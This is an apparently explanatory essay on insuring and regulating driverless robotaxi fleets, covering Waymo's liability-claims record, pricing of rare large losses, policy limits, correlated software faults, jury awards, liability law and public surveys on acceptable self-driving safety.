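An insurer has to set a price for covering a driverless fleet before anyone knows how often the worst failures will happen. Insurers also keep records of past claims. A liability claim is a demand for money from someone who blames the insured vehicle for an injury or damage, so these claims help measure responsibility, which most crash rates leave out.

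### Waymo's claims record

In December 2024, Waymo and Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), published a study of liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared Waymo's claims with those of human drivers in the same areas, first all drivers and then only those in recent cars with modern driver assistance. Waymo's counts and the percentage reductions in the table come from a summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. The human counts are calculated from the rounded percentages, and the ranges account only for random variation in Waymo's count.

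| Claim | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95 percent range | Reduction against recent cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | About 75 | 88% | 77% to 95% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | About 25 | 92% | 71% to 99% | 90% |

The reductions barely change when Waymo is compared only with human drivers in recent cars, so the age of ordinary cars explains little of its advantage. But the counts are so small that one more injury claim would have lowered the reduction in injury claims from 92 percent to 88 percent.

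Claims are much rarer than crashes. Through June 2026, Waymo reported 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, while the Swiss Re study found 0.08 bodily-injury claims per million miles. The two figures cover different periods, but the large gap is consistent with the crash descriptions, in which another vehicle had usually hit the Waymo.

A claim is still an imperfect sign of fault. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance and a co-author of the study, told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric" because insurers pay some of them for reasons other than responsibility. For example, an insurer may settle a doubtful claim because a trial would cost more. Injured people can also wait months to file a claim, so a count taken soon after the driving will be too low.

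Waymo commissioned the study, according to Fortune (2025), and Waymo employees were among its authors. Swiss Re has a reason to be accurate, since a reinsurer that underestimates risk loses money, but publishing a favorable comparison exposes it to that loss only if it also sells cover at a matching price.

The study counts claims, so it provides little evidence of how much the worst one might cost. A fleet with 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers could still have one claim large enough to bankrupt its insurer.

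### What makes a risk insurable

A private insurer usually wants many customers whose losses are independent, so that when a few have a bad year, the rest usually don't. It must be able to estimate how often losses happen and what they cost, and it needs a limit on how much it could have to pay. The premium must be low enough that customers would rather pay it than bear the risk themselves.

Everyday crashes meet these conditions well enough for actuaries, the statisticians who price insurance, to use their ordinary methods. Otuteye, Rousseau and colleagues (2023), in *Projection of On-Road Liability Losses for Autonomous Driving*, set out such a method for robotaxis. The expected number of injury claims is

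*N* = (*m* / *r*) × *P*(liable) × *P*(injury),

where *m* is the distance driven, *r* is the distance per collision, *P*(liable) is the share of collisions for which the robotaxi is at least partly liable, and *P*(injury) is the share of those that cause an injury. If a fleet drives 10 million miles and has a collision every 250,000, it will have 40 collisions. If it is liable in a quarter of them, and a fifth of those injure someone, the insurer should expect two injury claims.

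Otuteye and colleagues estimate the cost of each claim by starting with commercial vehicles and adjusting for differences such as speed, routes and the number of passengers. They assume the chance of injury is proportional to the square of speed, so robotaxis averaging 20 miles an hour would have an adjustment factor of (20/30)², or 44 percent, relative to commercial vehicles averaging 30. This seems a sensible way to price ordinary claims, but it is much less useful for the largest ones, which depend on unusual events and on juries.

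Robotaxis may also be expensive to repair. Ben Gardner, a lawyer quoted in Garlick's *Robotaxi incidents put autonomous vehicle risk models under pressure*, expects costly sensors to offset some of the savings from fewer crashes. If crashes fell by 80 percent but each repair cost three times as much, the total repair bill would fall by only 40 percent. This applies mainly to cover for the robotaxi itself, because liability insurance pays for the other party's car, which will usually be an ordinary one.

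### A price for the worst crash

Suppose an insurer covers a fleet with Waymo's record, and each injury crash costs it $50,000, an invented figure. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the insurer has to collect $33,500 per million miles, or about 3 cents a mile. Liability cover alone would cost less, because the fleet would not be liable for most of the crashes. At the claim rate in the Swiss Re study, it would cost 0.4 cents a mile.

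If the fleet also causes a $250 million loss once in 10 billion miles, the expected cost of that loss is $250 million divided by 10 billion, or 2.5 cents a mile. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would have such a loss about once in 48 years, and charging the extra 2.5 cents would bring in $5.2 million a year. The loss might come in the first year, before the insurer had collected enough premiums to cover it, so the insurer would also need capital or reinsurance.

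Nobody can confirm the rate of once in 10 billion miles. By the zero-failure bound, 271.3 million miles without such a loss would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates higher than one in 91 million miles. At that rate the expected cost is $2.76 a mile, about 110 times the cost at one in 10 billion. Goldman Sachs put the cost of insurance at around 50 cents a mile in 2025 and expects it to fall to 23 cents by 2040, according to Fortune. The road record alone therefore can't show whether the premium for rare losses would be so small that few customers would notice it or large enough to put the fleet out of business.

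No insurer would charge $2.76 just because the record can't rule it out. Human driving provides some guidance. If American juries made ten awards of this size a year for crashes on all roads, that would be one per 330 billion miles. A rate of one per 10 billion miles therefore allows for a driverless fleet that loses such cases 33 times as often. But this comparison assumes that driverless cars fail in much the same ways as people do, which is in doubt.

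An insurer can write this doubt into the price. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the rate is once in 10 billion miles and a 10 percent chance that it is once in a billion. The expected cost is then

0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 25 = 4.75 cents a mile,

nearly double the original figure. Bayes' rule shows how this price should respond to the record. After 271.3 million miles without a large loss, it falls only slightly, to 4.3 cents. If the fleet has one such loss over that distance, the chance of the higher rate rises to about 47 percent and the price to 13 cents.

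Insurers typically set prices for a year or a few years at a time, while a very large loss might come once in several decades. Besides the loss itself, the operator therefore faces the risk that the same insurer will triple the price or decline to renew afterwards.

### What a policy limit does

Insurers seldom have to price the whole of a $250 million loss, because liability policies usually have a limit on what the insurer will pay. The next table shows what the insurer's share of the loss would cost per mile at different limits. Two of these limits are the minimum cover that Arkansas and California require for autonomous vehicles. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026), 38 states have such rules, and the minimums in these two states are at opposite ends of the range.

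| Limit | Cost if the loss comes once in 10 billion miles | Cost at the highest rate that 271.3 million clean miles allow | Share of a $250 million loss left to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750,000 (Arkansas minimum) | 0.0075 cents | 0.8 cents | 99.7% |
| $5 million (California minimum) | 0.05 cents | 5.5 cents | 98% |
| $50 million | 0.5 cents | 55 cents | 80% |
| $250 million | 2.5 cents | $2.76 | None |

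With a $5 million limit, an insurer that badly misjudges the rate loses a few cents a mile. It can agree to cover the fleet without a firm opinion about the worst crash, because it would pay only 2 percent of that crash's cost.

The operator has to pay the other 98 percent, and if it can't, the victims go without that money. A subsidiary of Alphabet can probably find $245 million, but a start-up with one small fleet might not be able to, so the same policy protects the public much better in the first case. Because a parent company is not always liable for its subsidiary's debts, that protection also depends on who has promised to pay.

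Large companies often choose to bear some losses themselves. Otuteye and colleagues say the choice between keeping risk on the balance sheet and transferring it depends on the company's appetite for risk. For a company with enough money, it can be cheaper to pay small claims directly and insure only losses above a certain amount. A robotaxi operator may therefore have little insurance because insurers don't want to cover it or because it doesn't need much cover.

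Insurers pass part of their largest risks to reinsurers. If 25 companies each take $10 million of a $250 million loss, all of them can probably survive it. Sharing the loss does not make its frequency easier to estimate, so each company will want to be paid for that uncertainty.

### Pricing a new city

Even ordinary claims are hard to price when a fleet enters a new city. Actuaries handle thin records with credibility theory, which blends a group's own experience with the average of a larger portfolio:

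estimate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × portfolio rate.

The weight *Z* runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the amount of experience. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* applies the idea to the logarithm of a city's claim rate and derives an approximate weight,

*Z* = *kτ*² / (*kτ*² + 1),

where *k* is the number of claims in the city and *τ* measures how much cities differ from one another. If *τ* is 0.5, a city with four claims gets a weight of one half. It takes 36 claims to reach 90 percent. At the study's rate of 0.08 bodily-injury claims per million miles, 36 claims would take about 455 million miles, far more than Waymo has driven in any one city.

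For a kind of loss that has never happened, *k* is zero and so is *Z*. The approximation is poor at that point, since a long record without such a loss does carry some information, but it is broadly right. Insurers have to price cover for such a loss almost entirely from information other than the fleet's own claims.

The paper demonstrates its method on 648 Waymo crashes from federal reports. Reported crashes far outnumber claims, but the method still gives the four cities' own records weights of only 0.12 to 0.46. It supplements those records with data from other cities, giving more weight to similar ones. To measure similarity, it divides seven cities into cells about 460 meters across and describes each by its roads, land use, population and past fatal crashes. A neural network then learns which cells are similar in risk, so downtown Phoenix may be matched more closely with downtown Austin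 than with its own suburbs.

This is a reasonable idea, but the evidence for it is still thin. The paper estimates that the learned measure of similarity would need about 12 cities before its advantage could show up in the data. The forecasts for new cities also depend on an assumption about how much cities can differ. A standard choice produced ranges that spanned several orders of magnitude, so the paper adopted a narrower assumption. The resulting ranges were more useful, but their extra precision came from the assumption rather than from new data.

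Software updates are another difficulty because they can change the risk mid-policy. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* suggests that policies will need clauses on how the operator controls such changes and a duty to disclose release notes. It adds that underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts, will want incident rates for each software version and details of how the operator reverses a faulty update. An August 2025 update to Waymo's software led its cars to pass stopped school buses, and an insurer would want to learn of a change like that before the next renewal.

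### One fault, many claims

An insurer that covers enough cars can tolerate uncertainty about any one of them, but only if the cars' losses are independent. Suppose it covers 10,000 cars, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $50,000 claim. It expects 100 claims a year, costing $5 million in total. If the cars are independent, the standard deviation is about ten claims, so the insurer will pay less than $6.5 million in nearly every year.

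If every pair of cars instead has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 100 claims. The average cost is still $5 million, but a year that costs three times as much is no longer surprising. A larger fleet does not help:

| Cars covered | Expected claims | Spread if independent | Spread if the correlation is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10% of the expected number | 100% |
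| 100,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 99% |

Growth normally makes insurance safer for the insurer. But if the cars share a fault, insuring ten times as many brings in ten times the premium and also makes the worst year about ten times as bad. Otuteye and colleagues assume independent losses in their model but warn that this assumption could be vulnerable because, in principle, "there is only one driver at play here."

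Large numbers of robotaxis have already stopped at once from a shared cause. Besides the San Francisco power cut, Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes a malfunction in Wuhan, China, that stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road. An insurer could easily pay for a hundred stalled cars, since most cause small losses or none. A fault that made a hundred cars crash would be much harder to cover, but no robotaxi fleet is known to have had one.

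If one software fault did cause many crashes, the insurer's share of the bill would depend largely on how the policy defines an accident. Suppose a fault causes 100 crashes that each cost $1 million, and the policy pays up to $5 million per accident. If each crash counts as a separate accident, the insurer owes the full $100 million. If all the crashes caused by one fault count as a single accident, the insurer owes $5 million and the operator owes $95 million. However, an operator that has agreed to pay the first $1 million of every accident would pay for all 100 crashes itself if they counted as separate accidents.

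Reinsurers would have the same problem. If several taxi companies license the same driving software, a fault in it could lead all their insurers to claim at once, even though a reinsurer may have treated them as separate risks.

### The cover that insurers sell today

Some insurers do cover autonomous vehicles, contrary to the claim that no one will. Waymo's liability claims are one sign of this. In the clearest recent case, Waymo and the German insurer Allianz announced on September 16, 2026, that Allianz's subsidiary Allianz Partners would insure Waymo's European fleet and handle the claims. ECO's *Allianz vai segurar robotáxis da Waymo em Munique e Londres* (2026) names London and Munich as the first cities.

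According to cash-online's *Autonome Robotaxis*, Allianz's cover for Waymo includes motor insurance for the fleet and multinational liability programs, with protection against product-liability claims. A claim over defective software would probably fall under product liability. *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) reports that the companies will also develop new kinds of insurance for driverless fleets.

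Allianz agreed to insure Waymo's driverless taxis in Europe before Waymo had carried a paying passenger there. Hübner (2026), in *Allianz versichert fahrerlose Waymo-Taxis in Europa*, reported that paid service in Munich should begin at the end of 2027 and that the agreement will initially run for three years. Both facts limit Allianz's risk, because the fleet will drive few miles for much of that time and Allianz can reconsider once it has seen some claims.

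Hübner's report gives no policy limits, so the deal shows that a large insurer will cover a driverless fleet, but not that it will cover the fleet's worst possible loss. The same headline could describe a policy that pays up to €10 million or one that pays up to €500 million.

Lemonade, an American insurer, charges Tesla drivers about 50 percent less per mile while Tesla's Full Self-Driving system is engaged, PYMNTS reported. This is weaker evidence about driverless cars because, despite its name, the version that customers use is driver assistance. The discount suggests that Lemonade expects the system and an attentive owner together to cost less to insure than the owner alone, but it does not show what insuring the software without a driver would cost.

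Mondaq's *Autonomous Taxis Move One Step Closer In London* explains that London's first licensed robotaxis, which Uber will offer with software from the British company Wayve, must still have a qualified driver behind the wheel who keeps legal responsibility for the journey. An insurer can cover them much as it covers any other taxi, although its investigators will need the car's data to find out whether the driver or the software was driving.

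### Very large jury awards

American insurers worry about large jury awards as well as crashes themselves. Lawyers and insurers call very large awards, often those of $10 million or more, "nuclear". Mondaq's *Outsized Verdicts Persist In Florida Despite Tort Reform*, a commentary written from the perspective of businesses and insurers, cites a count of 20 such verdicts in Florida in 2025. The state had changed its law two years earlier, partly to restrain them.

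The case that most worries the car industry also came from Florida, where a jury in 2025 awarded $243 million against Tesla over a fatal 2019 crash. Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, reported that the dead woman's estate and her boyfriend were still defending the award before a federal appeals court in September 2026. They argue that the driver was misled about the safety of Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, and that defects in the car led to the crash.

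The car in this case had a human driver, and Actuarial Review's *Autonomous Vehicles Hit Bumps in the Road* notes that the jury found Tesla's marketing had contributed to the driver's false sense of security. Because a robotaxi has no human driver, the company can't mislead one in this way, but it also has no negligent driver to share the blame.

Most of the award was punitive damages, intended to punish Tesla rather than compensate the victims. Some American states do not let companies insure against punitive damages, because the punishment would then fall on the insurer. In those states, the operator has to bear part of the risk of a very large loss itself, even if insurers are willing to cover it.

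Juries also make enormous awards in crashes involving human drivers, so the risk of a ruinous verdict is not unique to automation. In June 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded a couple $176 million after a hit-and-run driver killed their two young sons (Insurance Journal, *Jury Awards $176M for Wrongful Deaths of Brothers*, 2026). The following month, *Jury Awards 78-Year Old Victim $56 Million for Crash* (Simpson, 2026) described a Massachusetts award to a man after an Amazon delivery driver hit his car.

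A crash could lead to a larger payout from a robotaxi company than from an ordinary driver. Most drivers have modest insurance and little wealth, so a lawyer who wins $50 million from one of them will collect only a fraction of it. A robotaxi company can pay, and its crash will probably be on video. *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports a leading underwriter's warning that lower injury rates may not curb robotaxi liability losses in American courts.

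Suppose the average injury claim against a human driver costs $50,000, and a robotaxi fleet has 92 percent fewer claims. The fleet's total cost will match that of human drivers if its average claim costs 12.5 times as much, or $625,000. If ordinary robotaxi claims also cost $50,000, one $56 million award in every 97 claims would raise the average that far. That rate seems too pessimistic, because very few claims reach a jury. But the Swiss Re study had only two injury claims, which is too few to rule it out.

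### Who pays the victim

The size of a loss also depends on what the victim has to prove. In an ordinary crash, the victim must show that a driver was negligent, meaning less careful than a reasonable person. When there is no driver, liability will probably shift toward carmakers, software developers and fleet operators, according to National Law Review's *Self-Driving Vehicles*. A victim may argue that the software had a defective design because it failed to predict what a pedestrian would do, or that the company failed to warn people about the car's limits. The United States has no federal liability law for self-driving cars, so the rules vary by state.

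Insurers care whether courts decide crash claims under negligence or product liability. A ruling on whether the car drove carelessly one evening applies to one crash, but a ruling that its software was defective strengthens the case of every other victim of the same release. Product liability can therefore correlate losses from crashes that happened years apart. Otuteye and colleagues assume that courts will keep using negligence for ordinary crashes, and they count expensive product-liability claims among the rare, very large losses. That assumption may prove right, but they wrote before courts had much chance to decide.

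Some victims have tried to apply the negligence rule for human drivers to automated driving systems. In *Nilsson v. Cruise Automation*, the plaintiff alleged that the driving system itself had been negligent. Such a claim would be simpler than a dispute over software design, because a court could ask whether a careful driver would have acted as the system did.

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when a self-driving car causes an accident, its insurer is liable to the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. APCIA's *Insuring Autonomy* (2026), a presentation by an American insurers' association to state legislators, describes this as an extension of the existing car-insurance model. ECO reports that Allianz favors the same principle, with motor insurance compensating victims first and the companies settling the final cost afterward.

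The British rule suits victims, since a person with a broken leg should not have to prove a fault in a neural network. It leaves that question to the insurer and the manufacturer, which can both afford experts. The insurer bears the delay and the risk of losing its claim against the manufacturer. If it pays £2 million and has a 60 percent chance of recovering the full amount, its expected cost is £800,000 plus legal fees, which it will add to the premium. Recovery will often depend on data that the manufacturer holds.

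The rule determines who must pay first after a very large loss, but it does not reduce the loss. British law already requires motor policies to cover injuries to other people without an upper limit, and insurers sell these policies to millions of drivers. This is strong evidence that insurers can accept a theoretically unlimited loss when they have decades of claims records, many independent drivers and courts that seldom make awards on the American scale. A robotaxi fleet has neither the decades of records nor the independent drivers.

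APCIA opposes both blanket immunity for manufacturers and strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. It wants states to set a separate insurance requirement for makers of automated driving systems, which would apply while the system is driving. APCIA's members would sell much of that insurance, so the proposal is partly commercial, but it would give each victim an insurer to claim from.

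A government could also cover losses above a set amount. Under a 2002 law, the American government promises to share insurers' largest losses from terrorism. A similar backstop for robotaxis would let operators buy cover for smaller losses at a steady price. But taxpayers would bear the risk of very large losses from a commercial taxi service, and operators would have less reason to reduce that risk. A compensation fund paid for by operators would be better, because the companies that create the risk would bear its cost. APCIA, an insurance trade group, is unenthusiastic about such a fund because of fraud in existing no-fault insurance programs.

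### Cover for other kinds of AI

Insurance against the mistakes of AI systems in general is harder to get than insurance for robotaxis. *Rogue AI*, the law firm Hunton's advice to businesses after the AI security incidents of summer 2026, warns of gaps in cover. Insurers contend that they did not write their general and professional liability policies for autonomous AI, so it is unclear whether those policies pay when a system discriminates, violates someone's privacy or harms their mental health. Hunton believes that the usual rules for reading a policy favor the customer. Car crashes are far easier to insure because the harm is physical, courts have long experience valuing it, and the law already requires someone to carry cover. Insurers are also beginning to cover other machines that cause similar harm. PYMNTS reported that the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine would start selling cover for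 AI robots in November 2026, costing about 20 percent more than conventional industrial insurance.

### What a refusal reveals

An insurer may refuse to cover a driverless car because it thinks the car is dangerous or because it lacks the data to judge the risk. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reported the position of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade group whose members write about half of American car insurance. NAMIC wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before its members price automated miles differently from human ones. A car could be ten times safer than human drivers and still have too short a record to provide that data.

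Insurers may also lack access to existing evidence. NAMIC (2025) complained that no clear legal framework determines who owns the data from an autonomous vehicle or who may see it. An insurer that can't obtain the record of a crash can't easily tell whether the software or another driver caused it. It may then charge more or refuse cover, even if the manufacturer has excellent data showing that the car is safe.

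Other reasons for refusal concern the insurer rather than the car. The insurer may already have too much exposure to the same software, or fear a particular state's juries. A fleet of 50 cars may also bring in too little premium to pay for the specialists needed to assess it. APCIA asks lawmakers to leave insurers the flexibility "to cover — or decline." This is a sensible request from a business, but it means that an insurer can refuse cover without making any finding about safety.

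An insurer's willingness to cover a fleet is an equally poor guide to its safety. Insurers cover teenage drivers and motorcyclists, who are much more likely than average to be hurt or to hurt someone, and charge them more. An insurer can also cover a dangerous fleet at little expense to itself if the policy has a low limit, because others bear the losses above that limit.

An insurer's price, especially for a higher limit, would be more informative than its decision to offer or refuse cover. Suppose an insurer offers a fleet $5 million of cover and will raise the limit to $55 million for another cent a mile. The extra cent has to pay for up to $50 million of any loss above the first $5 million. It would raise just enough to cover one loss of $55 million or more in every 5 billion miles, with nothing left for expenses or profit. An insurer that quotes this price must expect such losses to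 be even rarer, or it has made a mistake. If no insurer will quote a price for the higher limit, the reason could be any of those above, and the operator would have to bear losses above $5 million itself or stop driving.

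## How safe is safe enough: surveys, legal standards and safety cases

An insurer can price a driverless car's crashes without deciding whether the public should have to accept them. Psychologists have tried to measure what people would accept, usually by comparing the car with a human driver. Legislators have set their own standards, the newest of which require manufacturers to argue in writing that their cars are safe.

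### What people say they want

Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, analyzed answers from 549 people in South Korea and 499 in China, whom interviewers approached in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls. Each person rated a list of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, on a scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". They didn't have to say how many times safer a driverless car should be. About half rated the risks of ordinary traffic, and the rest rated the same risks in a future where cars drove themselves.

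The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers and compared the risks that equal shares of the two groups would accept. Half of the Koreans would accept one death a year per 100,000 people from human drivers, but only one per 455,000 from self-driving cars, which is 4.5 times stricter. Averaged over several such shares, the ratio for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. For injuries, it was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) had already included the Chinese results for deaths.

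The finding that people want self-driving cars to be "4–5 times as safe" compares the risk they say they would accept from self-driving cars with the risk they say they would accept from human drivers. Their answers are much stricter when compared with actual traffic deaths. South Korea's traffic death rate was 8.5 per 100,000 people, so a self-driving car would have to be 38 times as safe as Korean traffic before half of the Korean respondents would call its risk acceptable. In China, it would have to be 376 times as safe. But the actual risk from human drivers was also higher than half of the respondents said they would accept, by a factor of 8 in South Korea and about 90 in China. Liu and colleagues conclude that people tolerate more risk on the road than they say they accept because they need to travel.

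Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) surveyed a representative sample of Americans for *How safe is safe enough?* and received 1,745 usable responses. Some respondents imagined that Uber and Lyft offered self-driving cars and chose the lowest level of safety at which they would ride in one. The others answered the same question about a human Uber or Lyft driver. On the scale they used, 0 meant as many accidents as the average driver and 100 percent meant no accidents. Only 11 percent of those asked about self-driving cars said they would ride in one that was 10 percent safer than the average driver.

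Respondents also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66 percent, twice the one-third reduction that Goodall estimates for a careful driver. People who rated their own driving highly also demanded that the car be safer. In a second survey, of 896 people, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of American drivers.

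Shariff and colleagues tested whether overconfidence causes these high demands by trying to correct it in half of 1,925 online workers, who first read about the common tendency to overrate oneself. This group ranked themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the others, and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not measurably change. Overall, participants wanted a human driver to be safer than 68 percent of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent.

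Distrust may explain more than overconfidence does. In another study, Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi with average safety, driven either by a person or by software. The students found the self-driving taxi's risk less acceptable, which the researchers attributed to lower trust rather than greater fear.

More recent British work uses a different standard, the "competent and careful" driver of British policy. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a December 2024 survey of 1,000 people.

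| Safety compared with a competent and careful human driver | Willing to use the car |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

The first row is odd if taken literally. Goodall estimates that a careful driver has 2.2 police-reported crashes per million miles and the average driver has 3.3. A car with 2.4 would be slightly less safe than the careful driver but 27 percent safer than the average one, yet according to that row, fewer than one person in 25 would use it. Respondents probably did not think of it that way. In workshops for the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), people found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous and accepted it more readily once they understood that it meant better than average.

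The wording of a question can also make the public look much less demanding. In a second survey in February 2025, Suraci found that support for the widespread introduction of self-driving cars in Britain almost doubled if they would reduce deaths and serious injuries by 10 percent instead of leaving them unchanged. A 10 percent improvement persuaded few of the Americans in Shariff's survey, but they were deciding whether to ride in one themselves.

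Respondents also know little about the risk they already face. On average, those in Suraci's first survey guessed that 11,402 people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023, when the official figure was 29,711. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) makes a related criticism of the field, that researchers ask how risky self-driving cars seem but rarely how risky human drivers seem. Someone afraid of other drivers might accept a self-driving car that a less fearful person would refuse.

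### Why riders may not behave as they answer

Survey respondents put a number on how safe a vehicle should be, but someone who needs a ride usually has no safety figure to go on. They know the price, the waiting time and perhaps a friend's opinion of the service. People routinely take taxis knowing nothing about the driver's crash record, and few would insist on a driver from the safest third.

Attitudes can also change after a first ride. Shariff and colleagues caution that their respondents were judging a hypothetical future and could behave very differently in practice. They mention many anecdotes of nervous passengers who relaxed, perhaps too much, once the car was moving. Waymo's growth to more than 4 million miles a week suggests that plenty of people will ride, though its customers are only those willing to try it, and some of those miles are driven without passengers.

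Ridership is also a poor measure of public consent because it reflects only passengers' choices, and pedestrians can't choose which cars drive down the street. Even so, an earlier study cited in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration* found that pedestrians and cyclists saw self-driving cars more favorably than regular drivers did. They may be comparing the cars with the drivers who frighten them now.

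### The argument for releasing imperfect cars

If the public waits for nearly perfect self-driving cars, human drivers will go on killing people in the meantime. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, estimates how waiting would affect road deaths. It compares allowing self-driving cars on sale when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

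The number of lives saved in a year is roughly

*D* × *s* × *r*,

where *D* is the number of deaths if humans did all the driving, *s* is the share of miles that self-driving cars drive, and *r* is the reduction in deaths per mile. With 36,640 deaths a year, cars that are 10 percent safer and drive a tenth of all miles would save about 370 lives. If they were 90 percent safer, they would save about 3,300. Slightly safer cars therefore do little good at first. The case for early release depends mostly on *s* and *r* growing sooner because of it.

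*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lists the model's main inputs, which include how widely the cars spread, how much they change the amount people travel, how safe they are at first and over time, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two examples from the 500 futures it examined.

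| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first, compared with the average driver | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% safer | By 2035 | From the start |
| Share of miles reaches 80% | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

According to RAND, early release saved more lives over the long term in all 500 futures. *The Enemy of Good* makes the more cautious claim that waiting never resulted in fewer deaths and at best resulted in a comparable number.

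This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the 500 futures share the model's basic structure. The cars begin safer than people and improve with use, so an early start can hardly lose. In the two examples, early release brings near-perfect cars only five years sooner but gets self-driving cars onto the road 20 years sooner. Much of the gain therefore comes from buyers having more time to replace their old cars. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving company, and that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.)

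A regulator could not have carried out the 10 percent policy in any case. By the formula for proving an improvement, a fleet would need to drive about 51 billion miles to show that it was 10 percent less deadly than human drivers, which would take 245 years at 4 million miles a week. A regulator that tried to apply the policy anyway would sometimes approve cars that were 10 percent more dangerous, a mistake that RAND's two examples do not include. Shariff and colleagues call the difficulty of proving safety a chicken-and-egg problem, since only widespread use can produce the evidence that would justify widespread use.

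Waymo has since taken a course between RAND's two policies of releasing cars widely and holding them back. It began with a small driverless service, expanded as its record grew, and now reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. A company can therefore gain experience on public roads without first selling millions of cars that are barely safer than human drivers. This supports RAND's view that developers learn from driving, but it also shows that they have options besides the two in the report.

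### Three objections to early release

Even if early release reduces the total number of deaths, it may kill people who would otherwise have lived. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people over some distance and self-driving cars would kill 90. If self-driving cars fail in entirely different situations from human drivers, replacing the human drivers saves 100 people and kills 90 others. None of the 90 agreed to take part in what is partly an experiment, and a company profits from it.

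Human drivers also endanger people who never agreed to the risk, such as pedestrians killed by drunk drivers. A rule against imposing new risks without consent would have prevented the first cars as well as the first driverless ones. Still, the objection about consent has force when the risk is unproven, or when one group bears it for another's benefit. If driverless cars make passengers safer but cycling more dangerous, a lower total number of casualties is a poor justification for the added risk to cyclists. It seems reasonable to ask that early fleets stay small and that no group of road users becomes clearly worse off.

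Early release could also lead to more deaths later if a terrible crash turns people against the technology. The American Automobile Association found that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 percent in October 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018, the month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Shariff and colleagues connect such reactions to betrayal aversion, an especially strong dislike of harm from something meant to protect people. In one experiment, people preferred a vaccine with a 2 percent chance of not working to one with a 1 percent chance of not working and a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm, even though the total risk was almost twice as high.

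Kalra accepted this point. She told RAND that a backlash could halt the industry, and that the right time to release the cars was probably when they were somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In RAND's two examples, early release and waiting would each save an expected 580,000 lives if early release had a 47 percent chance of causing a backlash that ended the technology for good and left nobody saved. This comparison favors waiting, because it assumes that waiting carries no such risk. A permanent end also looks unlikely after the Cruise case, since Cruise closed but Waymo kept expanding.

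The last objection is that a machine should not make an error that a careful person would avoid, however safe it is on average. In the Department for Transport's workshops, people who considered examples of road incidents often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. There is a good practical reason to want this from a car, because other road users rely on drivers to do certain things, such as stopping at a red light, and can't protect themselves against a car that occasionally fails to, even if it drives very well otherwise.

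As an absolute rule, though, the objection would keep some cars off the road that would save many lives. People forgive human drivers for errors that a machine would never make, such as falling asleep, so it would be strange to count only the errors that a machine makes and a human wouldn't. A better response to the objection is to require developers to find and fix such errors quickly, even if the fleet's average safety record is already good.

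### The careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport decides whether a car can drive itself "safely and legally", guided by a statement of safety principles. The statement must aim to ensure that self-driving cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with the cars than without them.

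A robotaxi fleet could crash less often per mile than the average driver and still increase the total number of crashes. Suppose robotaxis crash at two-thirds of the average rate, which is Goodall's estimate for a careful driver. If they are so cheap and pleasant that people travel two robotaxi miles for every mile they used to drive, the number of crashes rises by a third.

The government published a draft statement in June 2026, in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). Britain's Law Commissions had earlier considered three possible standards:

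- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault;
- safer overall than the average human driver.

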